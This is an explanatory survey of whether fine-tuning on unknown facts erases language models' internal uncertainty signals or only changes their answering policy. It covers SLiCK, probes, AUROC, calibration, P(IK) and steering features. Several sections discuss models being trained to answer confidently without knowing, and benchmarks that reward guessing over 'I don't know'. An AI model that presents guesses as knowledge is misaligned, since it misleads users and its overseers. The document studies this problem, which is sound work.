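# Internal signals of uncertainty before and after fine-tuning on unknown facts

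## The question and how it can be measured

Large language models answer factual questions using what they learned in training, but they also answer many questions about which they learned nothing useful. A well-behaved model declines some of these questions, or at least assigns a lower probability to its answers. Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a general text predictor into an assistant or a specialist, can undo this behavior. After developers fine-tune a model on facts it does not know, it often answers every question with the same confidence, including questions it would have declined before.

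The wrong answers are easy to see, but the change inside the model is much harder to identify because quite different internal changes can produce the same text. The model's internal states may still separate the questions it can answer from those it cannot, and fine-tuning may only have taught it to answer in both cases. Alternatively, the states may no longer separate them, or training may have damaged the model's knowledge of facts it used to get right. A developer can read out the internal separation and use it to flag doubtful answers only if it survives fine-tuning.

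### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. It produces an answer one token at a time by repeating this step (Lambert, 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*).

Between input and output, the model turns each token into a vector, typically of a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer mixes in information from earlier tokens and writes an updated vector. The vector for one token at one layer is a *hidden state*. From the hidden state of the latest token at the last layer, the model computes a score, or logit, for each of the $K$ tokens in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into probabilities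 that add up to 1:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}}$$

Uncertainty can appear in a model's output probabilities or in its hidden states. The hidden states contain much more information, and they can encode a property without affecting the text. An *internal uncertainty signal* is any feature of the hidden states or output probabilities that distinguishes known from unknown questions, or right answers from wrong ones.

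In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the model's weights until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. According to Lambert, this stage builds the model's knowledge of the world, its fluency and its broad capabilities. A model that has only been pretrained is awkward to question. Goldberg (2023) points out in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that it may answer, continue with more questions, or remark that the question is important, since all of these follow questions in ordinary writing.

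*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) deals with that. Developers collect example questions with the answers the model should give, and continue training on them with the same next-token objective. For a question $q$ whose answer consists of the tokens $a_1,\dots,a_n$, training lowers the loss

$$L=-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(a_t\mid q,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})$$

which means raising the probability of the demonstrated answer. The formula has no term for whether the model had the fact beforehand. If anything, the push is stronger on a fact it lacks: a token that already has probability 0.9 contributes a loss of about 0.1, and a token at probability 0.001 contributes about 6.9.

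The *starting model* is the model just before the fine-tuning under study. It may have had only pretraining, or SFT as well. Papers call both kinds "the base model", which makes their results easy to confuse.

### The conjecture that fine-tuning teaches guessing

Researchers drew a worrying conclusion from this well before anyone ran a controlled test. An early statement is Leo Gao's *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021), a post about imitation in general. Behaviour cloning means training a model to reproduce an expert's demonstrations, and SFT is a case of it. Gao's worry concerns experts who know more than the model does. Write $x$ for what the expert does and $h$ for the information behind it that the model cannot see. A model that imitates perfectly learns the average over everything $h$ might have been:

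$$P(x)=\sum_h P(x\mid h)\,P(h)$$

Drawing an action from this average is equivalent to drawing a value of $h$ from the model's prior and then acting as the expert would after observing it. The model therefore acts on a guess about the missing fact as confidently as if it had looked the fact up. Gao adds that this failure comes without warning, and that a model imitating a less knowledgeable person fails in the opposite way, by gathering information and then not using it.

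If the model has learned the average in the formula well, $P(x)$ stays spread over many candidate answers whenever $h$ is missing. So Gao's argument predicts that each answer will sound confident, but the uncertainty signal in the output probabilities may remain intact.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the argument to chatbots in a 2023 talk at Berkeley. According to The Decoder's report of the talk, Schulman pictures the network as storing facts in a kind of knowledge graph, and fine-tuning as learning a function that operates on the graph and outputs tokens. Suppose a training example asks for the genre of Star Wars, with the answer "Sci-Fi". The graph already contains this fact, so the network learns only to output what the graph contains. If another example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, with the answer "Solo", and the graph does not contain the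 film, the network learns to answer without having the information, even though the training answer is true. Schulman expected the same problem in small models that train on a larger model's outputs, because the larger model's answers draw on facts the smaller one lacks.

Goldberg sets out the argument at greater length, crediting Schulman with it, and limits it to questions that ask for a truthful answer from the model's own memory, which excludes tasks such as summarising a text that the user supplies. If the model knows the answer to a training question, SFT strengthens the right association. If it does not, SFT forces the association anyway. The model may then memorise that one pair, which is harmless but not very useful. Or it may generalise and learn to produce answers without a basis, which is the reason for the slogan that "supervised training teaches the model to lie".

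Goldberg overstates this argument by calling it provable. Its conclusion depends on how much a model memorises and how much it generalises, which the argument does not establish. One commenter on the post objected that the argument fits a case where training changes only the last few layers. If training adjusts all the weights, it also writes to the store of facts, and the model learns "Solo" as a fact. Another commenter pointed to OpenAI's own InstructGPT results, in which models hallucinated less after SFT than before it. The first objection is a good one for facts in the training data, since a model that has truly learned a fact is not lying when it states it. But the objection does not cover questions that the model could not answer before and that training never touched. And if training can write to the store, it can also damage the facts already there.

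All three authors look to reinforcement learning for a remedy, in which the model produces its own answers and receives a score for each. Goldberg suggests a high score for a correct answer, a lowish one for *abstention* (declining to answer, or replying "I don't know") and a strongly negative one for an error. Put these at $1$, $0$ and $-c$. Answering then pays on average only if the chance $p$ of being right satisfies

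$$p-c(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c=3$, the model does best by answering only when $p$ is above 75%. But a model can learn such a rule only if something inside it varies with $p$. According to The Decoder, Schulman held that models seem able, at least on simple questions, to estimate whether they know the answer. The original conjecture is therefore about behaviour, but it assumes that the model has an internal signal to use. Whether that signal survives the fine-tuning that produces the behaviour is a separate question.

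Two groups then ran controlled experiments on the behaviour in 2024. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues found that a model's accuracy fell as it fitted unknown facts. Katie Kang and colleagues found that a model's responses to unfamiliar questions mimic the responses paired with unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data.

### Deciding what a model knows

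Testing this requires a way to tell which facts a model has. A single answer is not enough, because it can change with the wording of the prompt and with chance. Gekhman and colleagues introduced a procedure called SLiCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), which samples many answers to each question.

It uses short factual questions from EntityQuestions, such as "Where is Paris located?". The starting model receives each question in a few-shot prompt, after some solved examples of the same type. The experimenters drew ten sets of four examples. With each set, they recorded one greedy answer, which takes the most probable token at every step, and sixteen sampled answers, which pick tokens at random in proportion to their (slightly sharpened) probabilities. That makes 10 greedy answers and 160 sampled ones per question. The share of correct answers estimates $P_{\text{Correct}}(q,a;M,T)$,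 the chance that model $M$ gives the true answer $a$ to question $q$ at temperature $T$, where $T=0$ means greedy answering. This quantity is used to define four categories.

| Category | 10 greedy answers | 160 sampled answers | Share of EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | all correct | any result | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | some correct | any result | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | none correct | at least one correct | 17% |
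| Unknown | none correct | none correct | 36% |

For example, the model answered Ernest Holmes every time it was asked who founded Science of Mind. When asked what work Scott McGrew does, it gave "film director" and "actor" as greedy answers, but the correct answer, journalist, appeared among the samples. When asked where a place called Benedict is, it answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never Hubbard County, which is correct.

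When SLiCK used fewer than ten prompts, fine-tuned models correctly answered a higher share of the questions it had labelled Unknown, which suggests that some of those facts were already in the model before fine-tuning. With all ten prompts, fine-tuned models answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. Gekhman and colleagues also compared SLiCK with a simpler method that needs less computation and uses the probability the model assigns to the true answer being correct. When both methods labelled the same number of questions unknown, the model later answered many more of those labelled by the simpler method correctly. SLiCK requires 170 runs per question, more than 15 million for the dataset.

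A model that "never" answers correctly has only failed to do so in 170 tries. If it had a 1% chance of producing the right answer in each sample, 160 independent samples would all miss it with probability $0.99^{160}$, or about one in five. Requiring an exact match also adds some noise: of 100 answers that failed the match, 90 were wrong, 6 were paraphrases, and 4 were either more or less specific than the reference.

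More recent work shows that facts labelled as unknown can include some the model already knows. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), a model learned the identifier codes of terms in the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what genes do. After fine-tuning, it gave the right code for 5.8% of the terms that it had previously got wrong and that were left out of training. These successes were partly predictable, since they were more likely when the model could already sometimes produce the code under high-temperature sampling. So some of what looks like new knowledge is old knowledge that did not appear in a single greedy answer. Using specialised data does not guarantee that the facts are new either. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) reports that six starting models already answered between 3.8% and 6.0% of questions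 on supposedly new facts correctly, and its fact-by-fact runs discard every fact that the starting model gets right.

For long answers, knowledge has to be measured one claim at a time. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) describes a method in which a second model writes several differently worded questions about each claim in a training answer. A claim counts as known if enough of the tested model's answers state it and few contradict it. Using several questions guards against relying on one that gives away its own answer.

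A quicker method uses one fixed list of questions for all models. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes benchmarks of this kind, including SelfAware, which treats questions based on Wikipedia as known and questions without a settled answer, such as philosophical ones, as unknown. Li, Yang and colleagues object that a model does not retain everything in its training text, so it does not know the answers to some "known" questions. The two sets also differ enough in vocabulary that word features alone separated them with a score of 0.94 in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026). Labels made for a particular model are clearly better for comparing that model before and after fine-tuning.

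A *known question* is one that the starting model answers correctly under repeated, varied prompting, and an *unknown question* is one that it never answers correctly. MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown facts fall in between. SLiCK classifies them as Known, but *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) drops them to work with the two clear extremes.

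### The questions a good test needs

A dataset of unknown facts has to be split in two before training. *Taught unknown facts* go into the fine-tuning data, while *untaught unknown facts* are used only for testing. Suppose that after fine-tuning the model's internal signal marks the Han Solo question as known. The signal is right if that question was in the training data and the model now answers it correctly, but wrong if the question was left out and the model still doesn't know the answer. Pooling the two kinds of question hides this difference and makes the central measurement ambiguous.

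The last group is known questions, and the ones used for testing should also stay out of the training data. They show whether the model can still do what it could do before. They are also the baseline for the untaught unknowns, and the comparison of interest is how far apart the two groups are before and after fine-tuning.

Few study designs include everything needed to answer this question. Kaplan and colleagues train a model on known and unknown facts and test it on held-out known facts, which suits their purpose of measuring how much old knowledge survives. Their design doesn't test unknown facts that were left out of training, so it cannot show whether the model treats questions about them as known after fine-tuning.

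It also helps to have a comparison run that trains the same starting model for the same number of steps on known facts only. Any SFT teaches a format and shifts the hidden states somewhat, and this run shows how much of the change would have happened without the unknown facts.

### Three readings of a confident wrong answer

Suppose a model declined the question about Benedict before fine-tuning and afterwards answers "Texas" without hedging. One possible reading is a *changed output policy*. The output policy is the learned mapping from the model's internal state to what it says, including whether it answers or abstains. In this reading, fine-tuning changed only that mapping, and the internal state for the Benedict question is much the same as before and still differs from the state for a question the model can answer. This is the simplest form of the conjecture by Gao, Schulman and Goldberg.

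Another reading is a *changed belief*, meaning that the internal signal now marks as known what it earlier marked as unknown. There is no evidence for a more psychological sense of "belief" here. On this reading, the model would answer the Benedict question just as it answers questions about Paris, because its internal state would no longer differ between them in whether the answer is marked as known. Li and colleagues make a related distinction between self-knowledge, a model's ability to recognise what it knows and does not know, and self-expression, its ability to put its knowledge into words faithfully. A changed belief would be a failure of self-knowledge, while a changed output policy would be closer to a failure of self-expression.

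*Factual forgetting* is the loss of the ability to answer questions the model used to answer correctly. The starting model named Ernest Holmes every time, so if the fine-tuned model names someone else, it has forgotten in this sense. Researchers also call this hallucination. Gekhman and colleagues define hallucination as a wrong answer to a question the model knew after pretraining, and Kaplan and colleagues use a similar definition. But the original conjecture was about questions to which the model never had the answer. A drop in accuracy on known questions is therefore a separate measurement from a rise in confident guessing on unknown ones, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

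"Lost the ability" can also mean more than one thing. Gekhman and colleagues note in a footnote that the model may still encode something about the answer but produce a false one, or it may have forgotten the answer completely. Kaplan and colleagues likewise allow that some of these errors reflect damaged recall of a fact that is still stored. They consider whether the errors come from a learned habit of answering or from one of two kinds of damage. New facts might displace old ones because the model has limited room, or they might disturb old ones that have similar internal representations.

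Forgetting explains why an answer is wrong, but not why it is confident. If the model forgot who founded Science of Mind but its uncertainty signal still worked, the signal would mark that question as unknown, and a model that used to decline unknown questions would decline this one. A confident error on a formerly known question therefore also requires either a policy of answering regardless of the signal or a signal that still marks the question as known. In practice, these explanations will often apply together, and an experiment can at best show how much of the change each one accounts for.

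### Probes

To find out whether hidden states still carry the distinction, researchers train a *linear probe*. They run a set of questions through the model, record the hidden state $h$ at a chosen layer and token (often the last token of the question), and label each question $y=1$ for known or $y=0$ for unknown. Then they fit a logistic regression:

$$\hat y=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

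Here $w$ is a vector with one weight per dimension of $h$, $b$ is a single number, and $\hat y$ is the estimated probability that the question is known. Fitting means choosing $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$-\sum_i\big[y_i\log\hat y_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-\hat y_i)\big]$$

while the language model's own weights stay fixed. The test has to use new questions. A hidden state has thousands of dimensions, and with only a few hundred questions a linear rule can nearly always separate them perfectly, whatever the labels.

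After fine-tuning, researchers can test for the signal with either of two probes. A *retrained probe* is trained from scratch on the fine-tuned model's hidden states, and tests whether any linear direction still separates known from unknown questions. A *transferred probe* keeps the weights it learned on the starting model, and tests whether the original direction still separates them.

Two simple cases show how the results can differ. Suppose fine-tuning moves every hidden state by the same vector $d$. The transferred probe then computes

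$$w\cdot(h+d)+b=(w\cdot h+b)+w\cdot d$$

and every question's score shifts by the same amount. The order of the questions does not change. But if $w\cdot d$ is large and positive, all of them, including the unknown ones, land on the "known" side of the old threshold, and a careless reader would announce a changed belief. Now suppose that fine-tuning rotates the whole space, so that $h$ becomes $Rh$ for some rotation $R$. The transferred probe reads $w\cdot Rh$, along a direction that may have nothing to do with knowledge any more, and it can fall to chance. A retrained probe with weights $Rw$ recovers everything, because $(Rw)\cdot(Rh)=w\cdot h$.

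If a transferred probe still works after fine-tuning, that is strong evidence of continuity. If it fails, the result may mean very little without a retrained probe for comparison. A retrained probe that works shows that the information can be decoded linearly, but not that the model's later layers use it.

### Ranking and calibration

A probe gives each question a score, and so does a measure of the model's confidence in its own answer. Researchers measure confidence using the probabilities of the answer's tokens, the agreement among repeated samples, a percentage that the model writes out, or a probe. Any of these scores can be good in two different ways.

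It can rank well. The usual measure is the *AUROC*, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the score puts a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. For $n_+$ positive cases and $n_-$ negative cases with scores $s$,

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_+n_-}\sum_{i\in +}\;\sum_{j\in -}\Big[\mathbf 1(s_i>s_j)+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1(s_i=s_j)\Big]$$

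where $\mathbf 1(\cdot)$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only the order of the scores enters, so squeezing or shifting them all in a way that keeps their order leaves the AUROC exactly where it was. What counts as positive has to be stated each time. It may be "the question is known" or "the answer is correct", and the two can give different numbers.

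A score can also be *calibrated*, meaning that it agrees with the actual rate of success. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$\mathbb P(\text{correct}\mid\text{confidence}=p)=p\quad\text{for every }p\in[0,1]$$

so that out of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, one expects 80 to be right. No finite sample can check this for every $p$. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) approximates it by sorting the predictions into $M$ bins of equal width and comparing the average confidence with the accuracy in each:

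$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, and $n$ is the total number of predictions. A score of zero is best. Li and colleagues warn that the score depends on the width of the bins and on how evenly the predictions fill them.

An invented example shows how much ranking and calibration can differ. A model is asked ten questions, five known and five unknown. It answers all the known ones correctly and, by luck, one of the unknown ones. Fine-tuning changes its confidence but none of its answers.

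| | Correct | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 known questions | 5 of 5 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 5 unknown questions | 1 of 5 | 0.20 | 0.85 |

To compute the AUROC, we treat correct answers as the positive case. Six correct answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The five correct answers to known questions each have higher confidence than all four wrong answers, which gives 20. The lucky answer has the same confidence as the four wrong ones, and each tie counts as half, which adds 2. The AUROC is therefore $22/24$, about 0.92. It is the same after fine-tuning, because the two confidence levels rise from 0.90 and 0.20 to 0.99 and 0.85 but stay in the same order.

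For the ECE, ten bins of equal width keep the two groups of questions apart both before and after. Before fine-tuning,

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\tfrac{5}{10}\,|1-0.90|+\tfrac{5}{10}\,|0.20-0.20|=0.05$$

and after it

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\tfrac{5}{10}\,|1-0.99|+\tfrac{5}{10}\,|0.20-0.85|=0.33$$

The calibration error has grown more than sixfold while the ranking has not moved. (With a single bin for all ten questions the last figure would be 0.32, because the slight underconfidence on known questions cancels a little of the overconfidence on unknown ones.)

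Suppose this model abstains whenever its confidence is below 0.5. Before fine-tuning it declines all five unknown questions; afterwards it declines none. Its confidence still separates known from unknown questions, though its answers at this threshold no longer show it, and raising the threshold to 0.9 would fully restore the old behaviour. Platt scaling, one of the repair methods that Guo and colleagues tested, can also restore the old confidence values. It passes a score $z$ through $\sigma(az+b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. If $z$ is the log-odds of the new confidence, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, then $a\approx1.25$ and $b\approx-3.56$ turn 0.99 and 0.85 back into 0.90 and 0.20. Temperature scaling could not do this, because in this two-outcome form it only divides $z$ by a positive constant, which would leave the 0.85 above 0.5.

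Conversely, a model that gave all ten answers a confidence of 0.6 would have an ECE of zero, because six of the ten are correct. But its AUROC would be 0.5, because identical confidence scores don't help in deciding which answers to trust.

### What each reading predicts

The table shows what each of the three readings, in its pure form, predicts for these measures when known questions are compared with untaught unknown ones, before and after fine-tuning. The predictions differ, though not in every row.

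| Measure | Changed output policy | Changed belief | Factual forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained probe | still separates known from unknown | weakens, at the extreme to chance | forgotten questions move towards the unknown ones |
| Transferred probe | order survives, threshold may shift | unknown questions score like known ones | forgotten questions score like unknown ones |
| Confidence ranking | can survive | falls towards chance | survives if confidence drops on forgotten questions |
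| Calibration | worsens | worsens | worsens if confidence stays high on forgotten questions |
| Accuracy on known questions | holds | holds | falls |

Calibration is the easiest measure in the table for papers to report, but it is the weakest evidence, because a rise in ECE after fine-tuning is consistent with every column. Accuracy on known questions is stronger evidence because it distinguishes forgetting from the other columns, provided the experimenter prompts the fine-tuned model as many times, and with as much variety, as the starting model. Otherwise, the experimenter can mistake a change in how the model responds to one prompt format for a lost fact.

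Confidence ranking alone cannot distinguish a changed policy from a changed belief, because a changed policy can flatten the output probabilities while the hidden states still separate known from unknown questions. Probes are needed to check the hidden states. If the ranking in the output has gone but a retrained probe still separates the questions, a changed policy is the more likely explanation. If the retrained probe also fails, a changed belief becomes plausible, although a probe reads one layer at a time and the distinction may be present at another. The result is intermediate if a retrained probe succeeds but the old direction now scores untaught unknown questions the same as known ones. The old signal has then changed by the operational definition, but some trace of the difference remains elsewhere in the hidden state.

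When fine-tuning makes a model forget facts, the old labels go out of date, which can distort the probe results. Suppose the starting model knew the answers to 100 test questions and the fine-tuned model has forgotten 20 of them. If its internal signal works perfectly, it now ranks those 20 level with the unknown questions. The AUROC for known versus unknown, measured against the old labels, then drops from 1 to $0.8\times1+0.2\times0.5=0.9$, so the signal appears to have deteriorated. Running SLiCK again on the fine-tuned model and relabelling the questions brings the AUROC back to 1.

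## Signals in the starting model, and calibration after general post-training

Fine-tuning can weaken a signal of uncertainty only if the starting model has one. Pretrained models do, in both their output probabilities and their hidden states, although part of the signal seems to reflect how hard a question is for any model. General post-training, the mix of SFT and reinforcement learning that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot, often makes the output probabilities overconfident. In at least one case, a simple rescaling corrected most of this overconfidence.

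### Judging an answer after writing it

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested pretrained models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. In their first method, the model answers a question, then receives a second prompt containing the question, the proposed answer and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". *P(True)* is the probability the model gives to "(A)". The method involves no further training, so any information in P(True) was already available to the pretrained model's output layer.

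The tasks covered trivia, arithmetic, missing words, maths word problems and short programs. The largest model's answers were far more likely to be correct when it gave them a P(True) above 50% than they were overall. Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed near 50% for typical answers and was badly calibrated, but it still separated right answers from wrong ones. Adding examples mainly improved calibration, with less effect on this separation. On short-answer tasks, it also helped to show the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them, presumably because the prompt then showed whether the answers agreed.

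In a related test, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", and both accuracy and calibration fell. Even the largest model chose the new option too rarely, and adding solved examples did not fix this. So a gap between signal and output policy exists before any fine-tuning, since a pretrained model can have a useful signal about its answers and still be poor at rejecting all the options it is given.

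### Predicting success before answering

P(True) needs an answer to judge. The second method predicts from the question alone whether the model will get it right, and *P(IK)*, for "I know", is the predicted probability. To build the training data, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question at temperature 1. If 20 were correct, they added 20 copies of the question with the label "I know" and 10 copies with the label "I don't know". They then attached a new output, a *value head*, and trained it on these labels at the last token of the question. For a question with $k$ correct samples, the loss is

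$$-\big[k\log p+(30-k)\log(1-p)\big]$$

which is lowest at $p=k/30$, so the head learns to predict the model's own success rate.

The training adjusted the whole network along with the head, so this is not a linear probe. The result shows that a pretrained model can easily learn to predict its own success, which is a slightly weaker claim than that its hidden states already contained the prediction in readable form.

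On trivia questions held out from training, the largest model's P(IK) was well calibrated and reached an AUROC of 0.864. Positive cases are questions that the model answers correctly more than half the time. The table compares a head trained only on trivia with one trained on every task except the maths word problems.

| Test task | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
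| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Missing words (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Maths word problems (GSM8k) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

P(IK) trained on trivia transferred well to arithmetic but poorly to the missing-word task, where it gave every question a low score. Adding the other tasks to the training data raised the AUROC there from 0.606 to 0.853, so the poor transfer did not mean that the model was unable to distinguish the questions it could answer from those it couldn't.

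The score also responds to information in the prompt. P(IK) was 18% for the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. It rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although they had trained P(IK) only on questions without added context. This rise suggests that the score measures more than how obscure a subject is.

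Still, P(IK) might mostly measure how hard a question is in general. To check, Kadavath and colleagues trained it on two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same architecture but different pretraining data, then compared their scores on the trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. Model B's averages were 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. P(IK) does partly reflect something specific to each model, but the difference is only about six percentage points.

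A second check trained each model to predict the other's successes. Starting from B gave better predictions of what B knew (AUROC 0.872) than starting from A did (0.846), but the starting model made no difference to predictions of what A knew (0.863 either way). Most of the headline figure therefore seems to come from features of the question that any similar model can use. A retrained probe on a fine-tuned model could likewise score well by detecting how difficult the question is. Training the same probe on a different model's hidden states would show how much of the score comes from question difficulty.

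### Features for familiar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the signal inside the network and then intervened on it. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a hidden state $x$ as a sum of many candidate directions $d_j$:

$$x\approx\sum_j a_j(x)\,d_j+b$$

Training keeps most of the activations $a_j(x)$ at zero for any one token, so the directions that remain active tend to have recognisable meanings. These directions are called *features*.

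The experimenters asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They dropped the rest. For each feature, they measured how often it was active on the last token of known names and of unknown names, and took the difference. To find general features, they ranked the features by their smallest difference across the four types of name.

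The best features were in the middle layers and worked for all four types. The known-name feature was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men". The unknown-name feature was active on "Wilson Brown", a made-up player, and on "20 Angry Men". On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-name feature was active more often and the known-name feature less often.

All of this concerns pretrained models. Ferrando and colleagues then took the same directions and added them to the hidden states of the chat version:

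$$x^{\text{new}}=x+\alpha\,d_j$$

Across 100 questions about unknown names, adding the unknown-name direction made the 2-billion-parameter chat model decline nearly every time. Adding the known-name direction made it decline slightly less often, and it invented an answer about Wilson Brown, a name it had previously declined to answer about. When the researchers altered the weights so that no part of the network could write to the unknown-name direction, the model declined much less often. The effects were similar but weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

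Gemma 2's developers included chat training examples that encourage it to decline such questions. The simplest explanation of the result is that this training linked "I don't know" to a direction that pretraining had already produced. It would then have changed the model's output policy while leaving the underlying signal in place. This made the model more careful, but if fine-tuning can create such a link, other fine-tuning could plausibly remove it. The experiment does not show that the signal would survive in that case.

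There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, the added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states, which is a large change, although random features of the same strength served as a comparison. Second, a model may recognise a famous player's name without knowing the fact in question, such as where he was born.

A separate search by Ferrando and colleagues bears more directly on individual facts. Using only questions that a first-generation Gemma chat model had answered, they looked for features that differed between right and wrong answers in the tokens just before the answer. The best feature predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, it was active on phrases such as a fire's cause remaining "under investigation". So even when this chat model did not abstain, its activations contained some information about whether its answer would be wrong.

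### What post-training does to calibration

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints two charts from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the match was visibly worse after reinforcement learning. GPT-4 is long out of date, but these charts did much to establish the view that post-training harms calibration.

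Kalai and colleagues also explain why pretraining should produce calibration in the first place. Let $A$ be the set of statements to which the model gives a probability above some threshold. Let $p(A)$ be the share of the training text that falls in $A$, and $\hat p(A)$ the share of the model's own output that does. Now multiply the model's probabilities in $A$ by a factor $s$ and rescale everything to add up to 1. The training loss becomes

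$$L(s)=L(1)-p(A)\log s+\log\big(s\,\hat p(A)+1-\hat p(A)\big)$$

and its slope at $s=1$ is $\hat p(A)-p(A)$. If the model puts 70% of its probability on $A$ and only 60% of the text falls there, shrinking those probabilities slightly lowers the loss. Training should find so simple an improvement, so the gap should end up small. This is a weaker property than a low ECE, since it concerns a single threshold.

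Reinforcement learning instead optimises a reward, which typically does not penalise this gap. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined also gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. This scoring gives developers a reason to train models to answer regardless of the signal, but it does not reward erasing the signal.

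SFT uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, so on this argument the later stages should harm calibration most. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled many answers to each question, used another model to group answers with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the confidence. Across models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, pretrained models were reliably calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably calibrated in either case. In one family built on Mistral-7B, the pretrained and SFT models were both close to calibrated, and significant miscalibration appeared only after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

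In Nakkiran and colleagues' theory, a model has to adjust the probability of its first token to correct its overconfidence during training, so it must be able to estimate how its answers will be distributed before it has written anything. They therefore predict calibration where a model can easily learn to make this estimate from the question alone. If they are right, the hidden states of well-calibrated models should carry a confidence signal at the end of the question, where P(IK) and many linear probes measure it.

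### The temperature repair

Kadavath and colleagues also ran a quick test on a chat model they had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people are likely to prefer. The model's calibration looked very poor, but dividing all its logits by 2.5, a form of temperature scaling, largely restored calibration on three evaluations.

Suppose a pretrained model gives its preferred option a probability of 0.60 on one two-option question and 0.90 on another, and RLHF multiplies every logit by 2.5. The probabilities become about 0.73 and 0.996. Dividing the logits by 2.5 restores 0.60 and 0.90 exactly.

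The repair suggests that training had changed the readout, the step from internal state to stated probability, more than the information behind it. The temperature is a single constant applied to every question, so it can't add information about which questions are hard for the model. Whatever distinguishes hard questions from easy ones after the repair must already have been in the RLHF model's logits.

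The test covered only one training recipe, aimed at making a model helpful and harmless, and Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature cannot fix. The test also does not show whether the hidden states changed, since several internal changes could make the logits larger. Adjusting the temperature also cannot change which option ranks first, so it cannot correct a model that has come to prefer a wrong answer.

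More recent work suggests that the chat format also affects the readout. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) observes that earlier studies tested instruction-tuned models only in that format, so they could not tell whether the model or the format was to blame. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the format is at least partly to blame, because instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own than when it comes from the user. The fact is the same in both cases, so a change in stored knowledge cannot explain the difference.

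### Lower uncertainty is not always worse uncertainty

Fine-tuning also makes models' outputs less varied. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) compared pretrained and fine-tuned models from several families on sentence completion, mathematics, coding and stories. They measured the entropy of the next token, which is high when many tokens are plausible and zero when one is certain. They then added it up over whole outputs. Fine-tuning generally lowered both the entropy per token and the total, by amounts that depended heavily on the task.

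Entropy measures how varied a model's outputs are, not how often they are wrong, so this does not prove that fine-tuned models have lost their signals of uncertainty. Kadavath and colleagues had already found that entropy can mislead. Their largest model's trivia answers varied less when it was right, but on programming problems entropy became a worse guide to correctness as models grew, because larger models write many different correct programs. Cheng and colleagues also found that the uncertainty remaining after fine-tuning is more closely tied to meaning, as the correlation between entropy per token and the diversity of meanings among outputs nearly tripled. They conclude that fine-tuning reorganises uncertainty as well as reducing it. Their experiments do not compare known with unknown questions, so they do not show whether the remaining uncertainty is concentrated on the unknown ones.

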